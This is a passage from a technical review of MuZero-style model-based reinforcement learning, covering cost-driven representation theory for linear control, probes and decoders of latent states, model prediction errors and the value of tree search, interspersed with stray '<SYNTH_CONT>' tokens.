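$$\bar c_t\approx\lVert Mh_t\rVert^2+b$$

Here h is the recent history. The constant accounts for the randomness, which raises the expected cost by the same amount in every state. For example, if a number is equally likely to be 2 or 4, its average is 3 and its average square is 10, or 3² + 1. If it is equally likely to be −1 or 1, its average is 0 and its average square is 1, or 0² + 1. A deterministic model that predicts only the average can therefore predict expected costs correctly by adding one constant. Adding a constant may not be enough in the maze game Collect, where the goals are random and the value networks are convolutional.

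A single cost total can't determine the state, since (3, 4) and (5, 0) have the same length. The information comes from how the total varies over many histories. Suppose the history has two numbers and, after subtracting the constant, a regression finds that the total is

$$4h_1^2+4h_1h_2+h_2^2=(2h_1+h_2)^2$$

The encoder must then be 2h₁ + h₂ or its negative. In general, the regression fits a symmetric matrix N of coefficients for all products of two history entries. A standard factorisation then finds an M with MᵀM ≈ N. The number of clearly positive eigenvalues of N gives the dimension of the latent state. In the example, the eigenvalues are 5 and 0, so the latent state is one number.

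The factorisation determines M only up to a rotation or reflection, because rotating or reflecting all latent states changes no lengths and therefore no costs. This ambiguity does no harm if the dynamics function and the controller use the same coordinates.

### Learning the dynamics in two ways

The explicit version of the method keeps the encoder fixed and fits A and B by ordinary linear regression, so that Az + Bu is as close as possible to the encoding of the next history. This is latent prediction, but it can't cause collapse because the encoder no longer changes.

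The implicit version is closer to MuZero. It predicts the next cost total from the current history and input, again with a quadratic regression. Factoring the result gives the matrix [AM, B], which combines encoding with one step of the dynamics. Since M is already known, the program can solve for A.

Both versions then estimate how the latent state determines the cost of a single step, and finally compute the controller K from the learned model with the standard equations for LQG control.

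### A rotation that one-step costs can't detect

The implicit version factors two matrices separately, and the two factorisations can use different rotations. Suppose the predicted cost is the squared length of a two-number latent state z, and the true dynamics are z′ = 0.5z + u. The learned dynamics do the same and then rotate the result by 90 degrees, which turns (x, y) into (−y, x). The state starts at z = (3, 4), and the input u is (0, 0) in the first step and (1, 0) in the second.

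| | True latent state | True cost | Learned latent state | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one step | (1.5, 2) | 6.25 | (−2, 1.5) | 6.25 |
| After two steps | (1.75, 1) | 4.0625 | (−0.75, 0) | 0.5625 |

A rotation preserves length, so after one step the costs agree for every starting state and every input, and no amount of one-step data can detect the error. In the second step, the input pushes along the first axis, but the learned latent state has been rotated relative to that axis, so the push has the wrong effect on its length. If the second input were (0, 0), both costs would be 1.5625 and the error would go undetected. Detecting it therefore requires both a second prediction step and an input that changes the state's direction.

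Tian and colleagues call this coordinate misalignment. They correct it by also encoding the next history and finding the matrix that best maps the model's predictions onto these encodings. In the example, the model predicts (−2, 1.5) while the encoder outputs (1.5, 2). The matrix that turns (x, y) into (y, −x) corrects this pair and all others. Multiplying the learned A and B by this matrix removes the rotation.

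This step compares unrolled latent states with encoded ones, which MuZero's loss doesn't do. The proof for the MuZero-style method thus relies on a little latent prediction as well as cost prediction. Tian and colleagues remark that MuZero avoids the problem by predicting several steps ahead, as the two-step example suggests, but they don't analyse the multi-step loss. A cost predicted five steps ahead contains products of up to ten copies of A, which makes the minimisation hard to study.

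### The guarantee and its assumptions

The main theorem covers both versions of the method. The agent observes one trajectory of T steps while applying random inputs. If T is large enough and the history is long enough, then with probability at least 1 − p the learned controller satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^*)\le\frac{\text{poly}(H,d_x,d_y,d_u,\log(T/p))}{T}$$

J is the long-run average cost per step, and the numerator is a polynomial in the history length, the dimensions of the state, observation and input, and a logarithm. The encoder's error shrinks more slowly, as 1/√T. The excess cost shrinks faster because the average cost is flat near the best controller, so the excess grows with the square of the controller's error. With a hundred times as much data, the bound on the encoder's error falls to roughly a tenth and the bound on the excess cost to roughly a hundredth.

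The most important assumption for the encoder is *cost observability*, which requires that, without noise or inputs, every nonzero state leads to some cost within a fixed number of steps. The radiator meets this condition because it soon warms the room, but a lamp that affects neither temperature does not. *Towards Understanding (Cost-Driven) State Representation Learning for Control* (Zhang, 2024), a tutorial by one of the four authors, says that predicting costs recovers only the part of the state that eventually affects cost, while predicting observations recovers the full state. It presents this general picture as ongoing work. Because the theorem assumes that the state has no irrelevant parts like the lamp, it doesn't prove that cost prediction removes distractions. It also doesn't cover Havens and colleagues' pendulum task, where the extra pendulums never affected the reward.

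The inputs must also be able to push the state in every direction, and during data collection they are random and independent of the state. This matters because the regression has to estimate a separate coefficient for each product of two history entries, which would be impossible if two products always rose and fell together. The 2026 paper's main technical contribution is a proof that random inputs provide enough variation even in a single trajectory, where consecutive histories overlap. The system must also be stable, so that its state doesn't grow without limit under these inputs.

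The 2022 paper covers systems whose dynamics change over time, with a separate encoder for each time step and n independent trajectories. In the first few steps, the state may vary too little because the inputs have not yet moved it in every direction, so some eigenvalues of N may be zero. Factoring N takes a square root, which magnifies errors near zero. An estimate of 0.0001 for an eigenvalue of 0 produces an error of 0.01 in the encoder, while an estimate of 1.0001 for an eigenvalue of 1 produces an error of only 0.00005. The encoder's error in these early steps falls only as n to the power −1/4, compared with −1/2 later. Tian and colleagues note that, with too few trajectories, the learned controller may do worse in these steps than applying no input.

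### The price in samples

Sattar, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Layer Linear Auto-Regressive Models Estimate Latent States*, studied the counterpart that predicts observations. The first layer of their linear network compresses the recent history into a small hidden vector, and the second predicts the next several observations from that vector. They proved that the hidden vector approximates the Kalman filter's estimate up to an invertible change of coordinates, with an error that also falls as 1/√T.

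The two approaches differ in how much data they need as the system grows. For example, a history of ten steps with three observed numbers and one input per step contains 40 numbers. Predicting one observed number linearly from this history takes 40 coefficients, while the quadratic cost regression takes 820, plus a constant. Each time step also provides three observed numbers to learn from but only one cost.

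In the proofs, the gap is much larger. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Sattar and colleagues require a trajectory whose length grows as the number of steps in the history times the history's size, which here is 10 × 40 = 400. Tian and colleagues require the number of steps times the eighth power of the size, or about 66 trillion. Their bound on the excess cost also contains the 23rd power of the state's dimension, so doubling the dimension multiplies the bound by more than eight million. These are upper bounds, and the method may need far less data in practice. But Tian and colleagues acknowledge that cost prediction is less sample-efficient here, and attribute this to learning from a single number that depends quadratically on the history.

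In return, the method doesn't have to learn how states produce observations. This could save a lot of work when the observations are images, but the theorem doesn't show that it does. The bound grows with the 21st power of the combined dimension of observations and inputs, so it gets worse quickly as observations get larger.

### From linear systems to MuZero

MuZero trains its encoder and dynamics function together by gradient descent, which may stop at a poor solution. Tian and colleagues replaced this joint training with a series of regressions and factorisations that have exact solutions. Sattar and colleagues proved that their joint loss has no bad local minima, which gives gradient descent a good chance of finding the best solution, but their proof covers only two linear layers that predict observations. The cost-driven papers contain no similar proof for joint training, let alone for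 deep networks.

Linear systems also tolerate prediction errors unusually well. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) points out that values in linear control are quadratic functions of the state, so a small error in the predicted state causes only a small error in value. In Go, by contrast, a single misplaced stone can turn a win into a loss.

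Jiang constructed two counterexamples for a simplified MuZero loss based only on predicting rewards up to the end of each game. In the first, a random environment, the true model has an expected loss of 0.5 and a wrong model only 0.25, because the loss penalizes random predictions, as in value-aware model learning. Voelcker and colleagues observe that almost all common benchmarks are deterministic, so benchmark scores are unlikely to reveal this problem.

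The other counterexample is deterministic. Suppose a game lasts 20 steps with two actions per step and never gives a reward, but the model predicts one for going left 20 times in a row. Random play tests this prediction only about once in a million games. A model trained to predict each next state could find such an error much sooner, because it can detect a wrong transition at the step where it occurs. Jiang proved that the reward-prediction loss can need exponentially many samples in such cases, even if the data cover every relevant state and action well. The cost-driven approach therefore has no general guarantee in discrete spaces, but Zhang's claim, citing this work, that it "doesn't work" there is too strong, since MuZero plays Go.

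The remaining difference is in the data. Tian and colleagues use pure noise as inputs, so their method has no policy to predict and its cost totals describe random behaviour. MuZero learns from games it plays to win, and such data can hide errors in the dynamics. For example, suppose a system with one number follows z′ = az + bu, and its controller always chooses u = −0.5z. The next state is 0.5z if a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, but also if a = 0.7 and b = 0.4. The recorded states and costs are identical, so no loss can distinguish the two systems, however many steps the model predicts. But if a planner considers u = −z, the next state would be 0.1z in one system and 0.3z in the other. MuZero's exploration adds some variation to its actions, but the theorem doesn't establish how much would be enough.

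## What do trained MuZero latent states contain?

For some linear systems, theorems show what an encoder's latent states must contain if it predicts costs correctly. No such theorem covers MuZero's deep networks, so researchers train an agent and then inspect its latent states. Some plot the states, while others train a decoder to reconstruct observations from them or fit a probe, a small model trained to predict a single fact from the latent state, such as the speed of a car.

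### A car in a valley

In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues trained small MuZero agents on MountainCar, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it can climb out. The car's state is its position and velocity, and the encoder received these two numbers instead of an image. The latent state had four numbers, or eight in some runs. They plotted the latent states along the three directions in which the states varied most, which they found with principal component analysis (PCA).

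Before training, the latent states for all the car's positions and velocities nearly overlapped. During training they spread out until they filled the available space. Near the end, the grid of positions and velocities was still recognisable as a curved sheet, compressed in some places and stretched in others. The encoder had kept most of the information about the car's state, although no loss required it to.

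However, both numbers affect how soon the car gets out, so a correct value depends on both. MountainCar has no irrelevant fact like the flickering torch in the corridor, so the experiment can't show whether MuZero would drop one. The latent state also had little spare capacity, because MuZero's rescaling always sets one of its four entries to 0 and another to 1, leaving only two free to vary.

When de Vries and colleagues coloured the points by value, low values lay on one side of the latent space and high values on the other, although such states are often neighbours in the true state space. For example, a car that is slightly too slow to reach the top has to roll back for another swing, while a slightly faster one is nearly done. De Vries and colleagues conclude that MuZero places states close together if the car can get from one to the other in a few steps. But they note that MountainCar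 has only one goal, so states a few steps apart have similar values. The plot therefore doesn't show whether MuZero groups states by distance or by value, which the loss trains directly. A task with two equally good goals far apart could separate the two explanations.

### Two paths for one journey

De Vries and colleagues then plotted one successful run in the latent space in two ways. For the first path, they encoded every observation. For the second, they encoded only the first observation and unrolled the dynamics function with the same actions. The two paths diverged, and the unrolled one ended up in a different region. This happened repeatedly across experiments. The projection to three dimensions can't be the cause, since PCA can't create a difference between two identical points.

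MuZero's loss allows unrolled and encoded latent states to lie in different regions, but the prediction function then has to learn the same thing in both, and what it learns in one may not carry over to the other. De Vries and colleagues tried two additional losses to bring the paths of these states together. The first, a consistency loss they call contrastive regularisation, penalises the squared distance between the unrolled and encoded latent states, with a stop-gradient on the encoded one. The second trains a decoder to rebuild the real observation from the unrolled latent state. Both losses brought the paths closer, but the consistency loss had the larger effect.

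In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, MuZero solved the task about 75% of the time, and neither extra loss helped. In MountainCar, both sped up learning, the consistency loss more so, but all versions reached the same final score. De Vries and colleagues suspect that the extra losses matter more when rewards are rare, as in MountainCar, because the ordinary losses then do little to organise the latent space early in training.

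They also "blindfolded" the trained MountainCar agents, giving them a real observation only every so many steps, so that they relied on unrolled latent states in between. All versions solved the task with one observation every ten steps, although they were trained on unrolls of only three steps. One agent, whose latent state had four numbers and which was trained with the consistency loss, solved it with one observation every 200 steps. Each version was run only once, but ordinary MuZero's success at ten steps shows that an unrolled latent state can lead to good moves even when it lies far from the one encoded from the real observation.

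A consistency loss doesn't always keep the unrolled latent states close to the encoded ones. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) examined TD-MPC2, a control agent trained with such a loss. They measured how much of the variation in the encoded states the unrolled states predicted, where 100% is perfect and 0% is no better than guessing the average. In a CartPole task where the agent first has to swing the pole up, the result after ten steps was 97.4% when the agent received the true state, but 29.6% when it received images. They also tested a large TD-MPC2 agent trained on 30 tasks and found no correlation between this measure and the agent's reward on a task.

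### Decoders that leave the agent alone

Plots like these work for a car whose state is two numbers, but not for an Atari screen. A decoder can instead turn a latent state into a picture of what it contains. The cleanest way to use one is to prevent its errors from changing the agent.

Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, trained a decoder to reconstruct frames from MuZero's latent states in Chaser and Climber, two games that generate new levels. A stop-gradient kept the decoder's errors from training MuZero itself. In Chaser, the decoder could place the player's character precisely from the encoding of the current frame, but not from a latent state unrolled five steps. When the reconstruction errors also trained the encoder and dynamics function, the decoded position stayed accurate over several steps.

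This suggests that MuZero's own losses don't make the dynamics function track the character precisely, even though the character's position matters for the game. But the evidence consists of example images from two games, and the two decoders had different losses. The decoder attached to ordinary MuZero minimised the average squared error over all pixels, while the other also penalised the error on the worst pixel, which gives small objects such as the character more weight.

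*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), the paper that introduced EfficientZero, reports a similar test in which a separate decoder was trained for each of two frozen versions of the trained agent, one with the consistency loss and one without. Both decoders reconstructed the current frame well. For the next five unrolled steps, only the decoder for the version with the consistency loss produced recognisable frames.

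An encoder trained without any loss on observations or latent states can still keep enough information to reconstruct the screen. The decoder's failure on unrolled latent states is harder to interpret. The paper attributes it to a shift between the distributions of encoded and unrolled latent states, which fits the diverging paths in MountainCar. A decoder that works in one region of latent space may fail in another, even if the information is there in a different form. Training a separate decoder on each kind of latent state would show how much information the dynamics function loses.

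### Five games with a decoder

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues covered more games: Go on a 9 × 9 board, Gomoku (five in a row) on a 15 × 15 board, and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They trained their decoder jointly with the agent. At each training position, the decoder rebuilt the observation from the encoded latent state and from five unrolled ones, and its errors also trained the dynamics function and the encoder. They weighted the decoder loss by 1 in the board games and by 25 in the Atari games, where they also added a consistency loss.

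The table summarises what the decoder could rebuild from positions in recent self-play games.

| Game | From the encoded latent state | From unrolled latent states |
|---|---|---|
| Go | stones accurate | accurate for a few steps, blurred by step 20 |
| Gomoku | mostly accurate, with a few false, blurry stones | accurate for a few steps, blurred by step 20 |
| Breakout | outlines match, ball missing | paddle, bricks and score can blur |
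| Ms. Pacman | outlines match, moving objects unclear | Pacman, ghosts and score can blur |
| Pong | ball visible but blurry | ball and score can blur |

Guei and colleagues compared the decoded observations after 1, 5, 10 and 20 unrolled steps, and the errors grew with the number of steps in all five games. They also unrolled the model from the start of a game to its end and plotted the decoded observations with PCA. In Go and Gomoku, the path stayed close to that of the real observations. In Atari, it stayed close only when they restarted from a real observation five steps earlier, which is also the number of steps unrolled in training.

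They attribute the difference between board games and Atari to the visual complexity of the screens. That is plausible, but an Atari game also lasts much longer than a game of Gomoku, and its next frame depends less directly on the last move. The loss weights also differed.

The decoder did worse on positions from the first rounds of self-play, which were unfamiliar to the final network. It drew blurry stones in the wrong places and left out some of Breakout's bricks and the ball in Pong. The pictures also blurred when the search tried an illegal move. Neither failure shows that the encoder or dynamics function lost the information, because the decoder had learned from the same familiar positions and may have caused the errors itself.

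### How the decoder changes the result

Training a decoder jointly with an agent changes the agent it is meant to help interpret. In Atari, the decoder adds 27,648 target numbers for every latent state (96 × 96 pixels in three colours), while MuZero's own losses provide at most 20. The encoder can lower the decoder's error by keeping details it would otherwise drop. *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (2025) shows this effect with a linear probe, a much simpler readout. Adding the probe's error to the training loss of a latent-prediction model made facts about the game easier to decode and made the model's predictions drift less.

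Guei and colleagues checked whether the decoder affected play. In Go, the agent with a decoder was rated 1,089 Elo against 1,000 for the one without, which means it would win about 62% of their games. In Gomoku, it was rated 1,049 against 1,000, or about 57%. With the decoder, the average score fell from 383 to 359 in Breakout, rose from 3,733 to 4,529 in Ms. Pacman, and hardly changed in Pong. Hamrick and colleagues also found that a reconstruction loss left MuZero's performance roughly the same. But similar scores don't imply similar latent states, since two agents can play equally well even if only one encodes the background.

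Guei and colleagues then varied the weight of the decoder loss in Go and Breakout, with and without the consistency loss. The table gives Elo ratings for Go and average scores for Breakout.

| Decoder weight (Go / Breakout) | Go | Go with consistency loss | Breakout | Breakout with consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 / 1 | 1,131 | 965 | 351 | 384 |
| 0.5 / 15 | 919 | 1,035 | 351 | 382 |
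| 1 / 25 | 1,089 | 977 | 331 | 359 |
| 2 / 35 | 947 | 1,040 | 367 | 359 |

Playing strength shows no clear trend with the decoder weight. In Go, the ratings go down, up and down again in one column and do the reverse in the other. A 200-game match has an uncertainty of about ±50 Elo points, so some of these networks probably differ in strength, but ordinary variation between training runs could explain the differences.

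The pictures changed much more than the scores. In Breakout, they were mostly wrong with a decoder weight of 15 or less and much better at 25 or more. In Go, they were clear at every weight, but at weights below 1 the decoder misplaced stones in a *ko*, a situation where the rules forbid an immediate recapture because it would repeat the position. A larger weight trains both the encoder and the decoder harder, so better pictures don't necessarily mean that the latent state contains more. The consistency loss gives firmer evidence because it made the Breakout pictures markedly clearer without directly training the decoder, so the latent states themselves must have changed.

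The pictures therefore show what MuZero's latent states can contain when training encourages it. The frozen and stop-gradient decoders are better evidence of what ordinary MuZero's latent states contain, although they cover fewer examples.

### The missing ball

A latent state can contain information that is missing from the decoder's reconstruction. In Breakout, the reconstruction shows no ball, but the agent with the decoder still averaged 359 points, compared with 30.5 for the human tester. To return the ball that often, the agent has to move the paddle to the right place, and its search gets all its information about the screen from the encoded latent state. That state must therefore contain something about where the ball is or will land.

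The decoder's loss explains why it might leave the ball out. The ball covers only a few pixels, and uncertainty about its position blurs it, just as it blurred the moving goals in Collect. If the latent state narrows the position down to ten equally likely places that don't overlap, the picture with the lowest loss shows a practically invisible ball in each, at a tenth of its normal brightness. That information could still be enough to start moving the paddle in the right direction.

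A good reconstruction can also be misleading, because the decoder can draw details that the latent state doesn't contain. For example, the walls of a maze are the same in every frame of a level, so the decoder can store them in its own weights. Only the parts of the picture that vary from frame to frame are evidence about the latent state. This is less of a problem in the board games, where stones can appear on any point.

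### Hidden cards

A probe avoids some of these difficulties because it tests for one fact at a time, so a small ball counts as much as a large wall. *SkyNet* (Haile, 2026) used linear probes on a MuZero agent that plays the card game Skyjo. Each player has a grid of twelve cards worth between −2 and 12 points, most of them face down at first, and the lowest total wins. The encoder receives the values of the visible cards but only an "unknown" marker for each face-down card.

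Haile collected latent states from 44,179 decisions in 150 games and fitted a probe, a weighted sum of a state's 512 entries, to each of seven features of the game. Each probe is scored by R², the share of the feature's variation that it predicts on examples it wasn't fitted to. A perfect probe scores 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and a probe that does worse than guessing the average has a negative score. The table shows the main results for the ordinary MuZero agent.

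| Feature | Can the player see it? | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Number of face-down cards | yes | 0.748 |
| Cards left in the deck | yes | about 0.71 to 0.77 |
| Sum of visible cards | yes | 0.477 |
| Sum of the player's own face-down cards | no | not positive |
| Sum of the opponent's face-down cards | no | not positive |
| True lead in points, including hidden cards | no | −1.062 |

The probe could read the visible features from the latent state fairly well. However, it explained only about half of the variance in the sum of the visible cards, even though the observation determines that sum exactly and the sum is part of the score. For the lead in points, the probe's squared error was about twice that of always guessing the average.

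Haile also tested SkyNet, a MuZero variant trained to predict the winner and the final ranking. SkyNet also adds information about the player's identity to the latent state. SkyNet's R² was 0.076 for the player's own hidden cards and 0.168 for the opponent's. Haile concludes that the extra losses preserve traces of hidden information that the baseline "discards entirely".

The results don't show that the encoder discards the hidden card values, because it never received them. It can only estimate them, most simply from the number of face-down cards. The average card in the Skyjo deck is worth about 5.1 points, so ten face-down cards are worth about 51 points on average and two are worth about 10. A probe that can recover the number of a player's face-down cards should therefore predict their sum better than a constant guess does. If the count in the table refers to the same player's cards,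 the failure to predict the hidden sum points to a problem with the probe.

Overfitting is probably one problem. Successive decisions in a game share most of their hidden cards, so the 44,179 examples contain far fewer independent deals. A probe with 512 weights can therefore fit chance patterns in its training games, which would also explain how R² could fall as low as −1.062. Training the probe with a stronger penalty on its weights, or on more games, would test this.

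A linear probe can also miss information that is present in a more complicated form. *LeWorldModel* (2026) explains that linear probes test whether information is directly accessible, while nonlinear probes can also find it when it is entangled with other information. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider demonstrated the difference by scrambling the state of CartPole with a nonlinear function that can be undone exactly, so no information was lost. A small neural network could still recover the state, but a linear probe did poorly.

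### Readable but unused

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained nonlinear probes to predict positions and velocities from the frozen latent states of TD-MPC2 and two other agents in three simple control tasks. They expressed each probe's error as a percentage of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled answers, which can't learn anything useful. In most conditions, the errors were 0–7% for positions and 3–22% for velocities. A single frame doesn't show motion, and when they trained TD-MPC2 on CartPole with one frame at a time instead of three, the velocity error rose from 11% to 131%, so the probe did no better than the control.

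They then gave the three-frame agent the true velocities as an extra input during training. The velocity probe's error fell from 11% to 2%, but the agent's score changed little, so the agent either didn't need the more accurate velocity information in its latent state or didn't use it.

*Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) found a larger gap between probe scores and performance in PushT, where a robot has to push a T-shaped block into position. Four versions of a latent-prediction model had nearly the same probe scores (R² of 0.89 or 0.90 for the state), but their success rates ranged from 49% to 93%. Unlike MuZero, these models learn mainly by predicting latent states. Still, the result shows that latent states can differ greatly in how useful they are for planning even when a probe can read them equally well.

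Testing whether an agent uses a feature requires changing that feature in the latent state while leaving the rest alone. In Breakout, for example, one could find the direction in latent space that corresponds to the ball's horizontal position, shift the latent state along it, and see whether the search moves the paddle to match. De Vries, Guei, Haile and their colleagues didn't run this kind of test on their MuZero agents.

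## How accurate are the model's predictions, and what does planning gain from them?

One can test the accuracy of predictions made from a latent state by comparing them with what happens when the agent takes the same actions in the real environment. Probes and decoders don't measure this accuracy, only what the state contains.

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues ran this test on small agents. They trained 30 on Cart Pole, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander and 20 on Breakout, and saved each agent's weights at several stages of training. The agents had no decoder and no consistency loss. Training unrolled the model for ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and for five in Breakout. All three environments are deterministic, so chance can't explain an error in a predicted reward.

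### Errors along a sequence of actions

For a sequence of h actions, the value prediction error is the difference between the real and the predicted discounted rewards:

$$\left|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}-\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k \hat r_{t+k}\right|$$

The predicted rewards r̂ come from encoding the first state and unrolling the dynamics function. The measure leaves out the value network, so it tests only the encoder and the dynamics function.

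Cart Pole gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the pole stays up. If ten pushes to the left topple the pole after eight steps, a model that predicts a reward of 1 for all ten steps is wrong by about 2, although it is exactly right for every sequence that keeps the pole up. He and colleagues calculated the error for a whole policy by averaging these differences over the action sequences the policy would choose, so overestimates and underestimates can cancel.

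The first test covered the easiest case, the agent's own behaviour policy, which had produced the training data. Errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew with every added step in all three environments, so the models were not fully value equivalent even for this policy. The guarantee in the theorem about MuZero's loss is too loose to rule this out. Errors fell towards the end of training, possibly because the policy was changing less by then.

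Next, He and colleagues ranked every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole (256 in total), and of four actions in the other two environments, by how likely the behaviour policy was to choose it. The model's error was larger for less likely sequences, and this pattern seemed to get stronger with training. Once a policy becomes nearly deterministic, it supplies very little data about the actions it rarely chooses.

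No sensible agent would choose most of those sequences, so errors on them might do little harm. Errors on better policies are more serious, because a search can find a better policy only if the model rates it as better. He and colleagues therefore used each saved model to evaluate the policies that the same agent followed at other stages of training. Each model was most accurate for the policy of its own stage, and early models' evaluations of later policies were badly wrong in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because different policies earn similar rewards within five steps. Over 50 steps the effect was clearer in all three environments, but 50 steps is five to ten times as far as the models were unrolled in training.

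Value networks can have the same problem. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tested TD-MPC2's value networks on the dog-running task, using a strong policy from another agent. When TD-MPC2 had trained without its planner, the networks greatly underestimated the strong policy's value and predicted almost the same value for every episode. The errors were much smaller when it had trained with the planner, probably because the planner also tries random actions and so collects more varied data.

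*TD-M(PC)²* (2025) analyses a drawback of collecting data with a planner. The value function has to evaluate the learned policy, but the data come from the planner's actions. If the planner avoids states that the learned policy would visit, overestimated values there go uncorrected. The paper's remedy is to constrain the policy.

### Searching with and without the policy prior

He and colleagues then measured how much these errors limit planning. To isolate the model, they removed the value network from the search. From each new node, the search took random actions inside the model and added up the predicted rewards, for up to 16 steps in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout. They ran this search with the learned model and with the true one. They also compared the usual policy prior with a uniform prior, and called the search with the uniform prior "free search" because nothing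 steers it towards familiar actions.

| Environment | Free search with the learned model | Search with the learned model and the policy prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | works to some degree, far below the true model | beats the policy prior alone, but gains much less than with the true model |
| Lunar Lander | fails completely | beats the policy prior alone, but gains much less than with the true model |
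| Breakout | fails completely | improves with more simulations, but never beats the policy prior alone |

This test is harsh because random play consists largely of the unlikely sequences that the model predicts worst, and in Lunar Lander it could run for 128 steps in a model trained on ten. Planning with the true model also used random play, so the gap between the true and learned models does come from model error. Ordinary MuZero uses a value network instead of random play, and planning this way clearly beat the policy prior throughout training in all three environments. He and colleagues point out that some of that gain may come from the value network rather than the model.

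With the true model, replacing the policy prior with a uniform one mainly slows planning, and extra simulations make up for much of the difference. With the learned model, the gap in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander was larger and didn't close quickly. He and colleagues attribute this to training, which pushes the policy prior to match the behaviour policy, so that it favours the actions on which the model is accurate.

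In MuZero's search formula, an action's prior can strongly affect whether the search tries it. After 50 visits to a state, an untried action with a prior of 0.25 gets a bonus of 1.25 × 0.25 × √50 = 2.2. Rescaled values lie between 0 and 1, so the search is almost certain to try the action. With a prior of 0.01, the bonus is only 0.09, and the search will probably never try the action, so any absurd reward the model would predict for it will have no effect.

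He et al. tested their explanation in Cart Pole, using agents after 2,000 training steps. With the policy prior, the visits at the root stayed closer to the prior, and the model predicted values along the simulated paths more accurately. These results directly support the explanation, but they come from a single environment at one early stage of training.

The protection also makes the search neglect good actions that the policy hasn't discovered yet. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, Spaan and colleagues, 2022) deals with uncertainty explicitly, using a search that estimates how uncertain the model's predictions are because of limited data. The search carries that uncertainty up the tree along with the values and uses it to decide where to explore. It solved versions of Deep Sea, a standard test of exploration with rare rewards, that ordinary AlphaZero and MuZero practically can't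 solve.

Planning would still need a prior even with a perfect model. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* tests MuZero with breadth-first search in place of its usual tree search. Breadth-first search tries every action at one depth before going deeper, ignores the prior and finally picks the action with the highest value. Performance collapsed with any amount of this search, even when a true simulator replaced the learned model. Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, has only five actions, yet trying each one once and taking the one with the highest value was much worse than following the policy prior. With a true simulator, the fault has to lie in the value network, which had little training on positions that follow unlikely moves. Picking the highest value then favours the network's overestimates.

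### Longer searches in Go and Atari

In Go, MuZero got better as its searches grew, although the evidence above might suggest the opposite. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero with searches of 800 simulations, which take about 0.1 seconds, and then let the finished agent search for up to 10 seconds per move. Over that whole range, it played about as well as AlphaZero, whose search uses the real rules.

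MuZero trained with 50 simulations per move on the 57 Atari games. In testing, its average score rose slightly up to about 100 simulations, then levelled off and dipped a little. Even one simulation, which amounts to following the policy prior, gave good results. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the policy had already learned most of what search could add, and that the model is less accurate in Atari than in Go.

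Guei and colleagues found a similar split with much smaller agents, trained with only 16 simulations per move in the board games and 18 in Atari. More simulations made the agents stronger in 9 × 9 Go and Gomoku. In Pong, the score stayed the same because it was already near the maximum. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, the score fell once the search reached thousands of simulations.

Search depth may explain part of the difference. In Go and Gomoku, the search tree reached an average depth of 15 steps after 400 simulations and 30 steps only after more than 10,000. In Pong, it reached 15 steps after 50 simulations and 30 after a little over 400. The same number of simulations can therefore take an Atari model much further than a board game model past the five steps unrolled in training.

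### How a search can tolerate wrong values

Go searches also went well beyond five steps, so something must limit the effect of prediction errors there. Guei and colleagues examined averaging, because MCTS evaluates a move by the mean of many values. Following real games, they compared the mean of N values from encoded latent states with the mean from unrolled ones, using N = 1, 15 and 30 to match the tree depths above.

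In Go, single values became less accurate as the unrolling went on, but their averages were much more accurate. The unrolled values seem to have scattered around the encoded ones, so that their errors cancelled when averaged, as +0.3, −0.2, +0.2 and −0.3 do. In Gomoku, the error levelled off at about 0.2. Averaging made no real difference in Pong, where the errors stayed within a narrow range but were consistently biased in one direction. Such a bias is often harmless, because adding 0.2 to the value of every move doesn't change which move looks best.

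Guei and colleagues connect this to a classic theorem, which says that a related form of tree search finds the best action if it runs for long enough. If each simulation returns the true value plus an error, the average result of action i is

$$\bar X_i=\mu_i+\Delta_i$$

where μ is the action's true value and Δ the average error. The theorem still holds if Δ shrinks to zero as simulations accumulate. They support this assumption with the Go measurements, but those come from moves that the agents really played, which is where He and colleagues found the smallest errors. A search also has a preference for moves that the model overrates, so the errors in its tree needn't average out. The measurements also use the network's own encoded values as the standard, so they can't detect a mistake that both kinds of latent state share.

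MuZero's search can also go wrong at the end of a game, because it can't detect that the game is over. Guei and colleagues decoded a Gomoku search tree in which the search continued after Black had won, and White then also got five in a row. The predicted value still favoured Black. Such impossible positions take up more of the tree near the end of a game and in larger searches. Guei and colleagues also unrolled 500 games from the first move to 100 steps past the last, and the values still matched the real result for about ten steps past the end. MuZero treats final positions as absorbing states in training, which would explain this, although training never unrolls the model for more than five steps.

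Other errors depended on the game. In Go and Gomoku, the model was less accurate after the second player's moves than after the first player's. In Pong, the reward errors had regular spikes because the model predicted points at slightly the wrong time.

### Does search help more in training or in play?

If the policy prior learns what the search finds, most of the benefit of planning should come during training. Hamrick and colleagues tested this by switching the search off in different parts of MuZero. They used eight environments: three simulated robot control tasks, the Atari games Hero and Ms. Pacman, a small Pacman game called Minipacman, Sokoban and 9 × 9 Go.

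The simplest variant looked only one step ahead to compute its policy targets and chose its moves from the policy prior. The other variants used the full search to compute targets, to choose moves during training, or for both. None of the variants searched during testing. In the table, an untrained agent scores 0 and the full MuZero, which also searches during testing, scores 100.

| Task | Search for training moves only | Search for targets only | Search for both |
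|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 27.7 | −0.1 | 32.6 |
| 9 × 9 Go | 34.5 | 48.8 | 55.5 |
| Humanoid | 86.2 | 77.3 | 87.7 |
| Sokoban | 0.0 | 69.4 | 88.1 |
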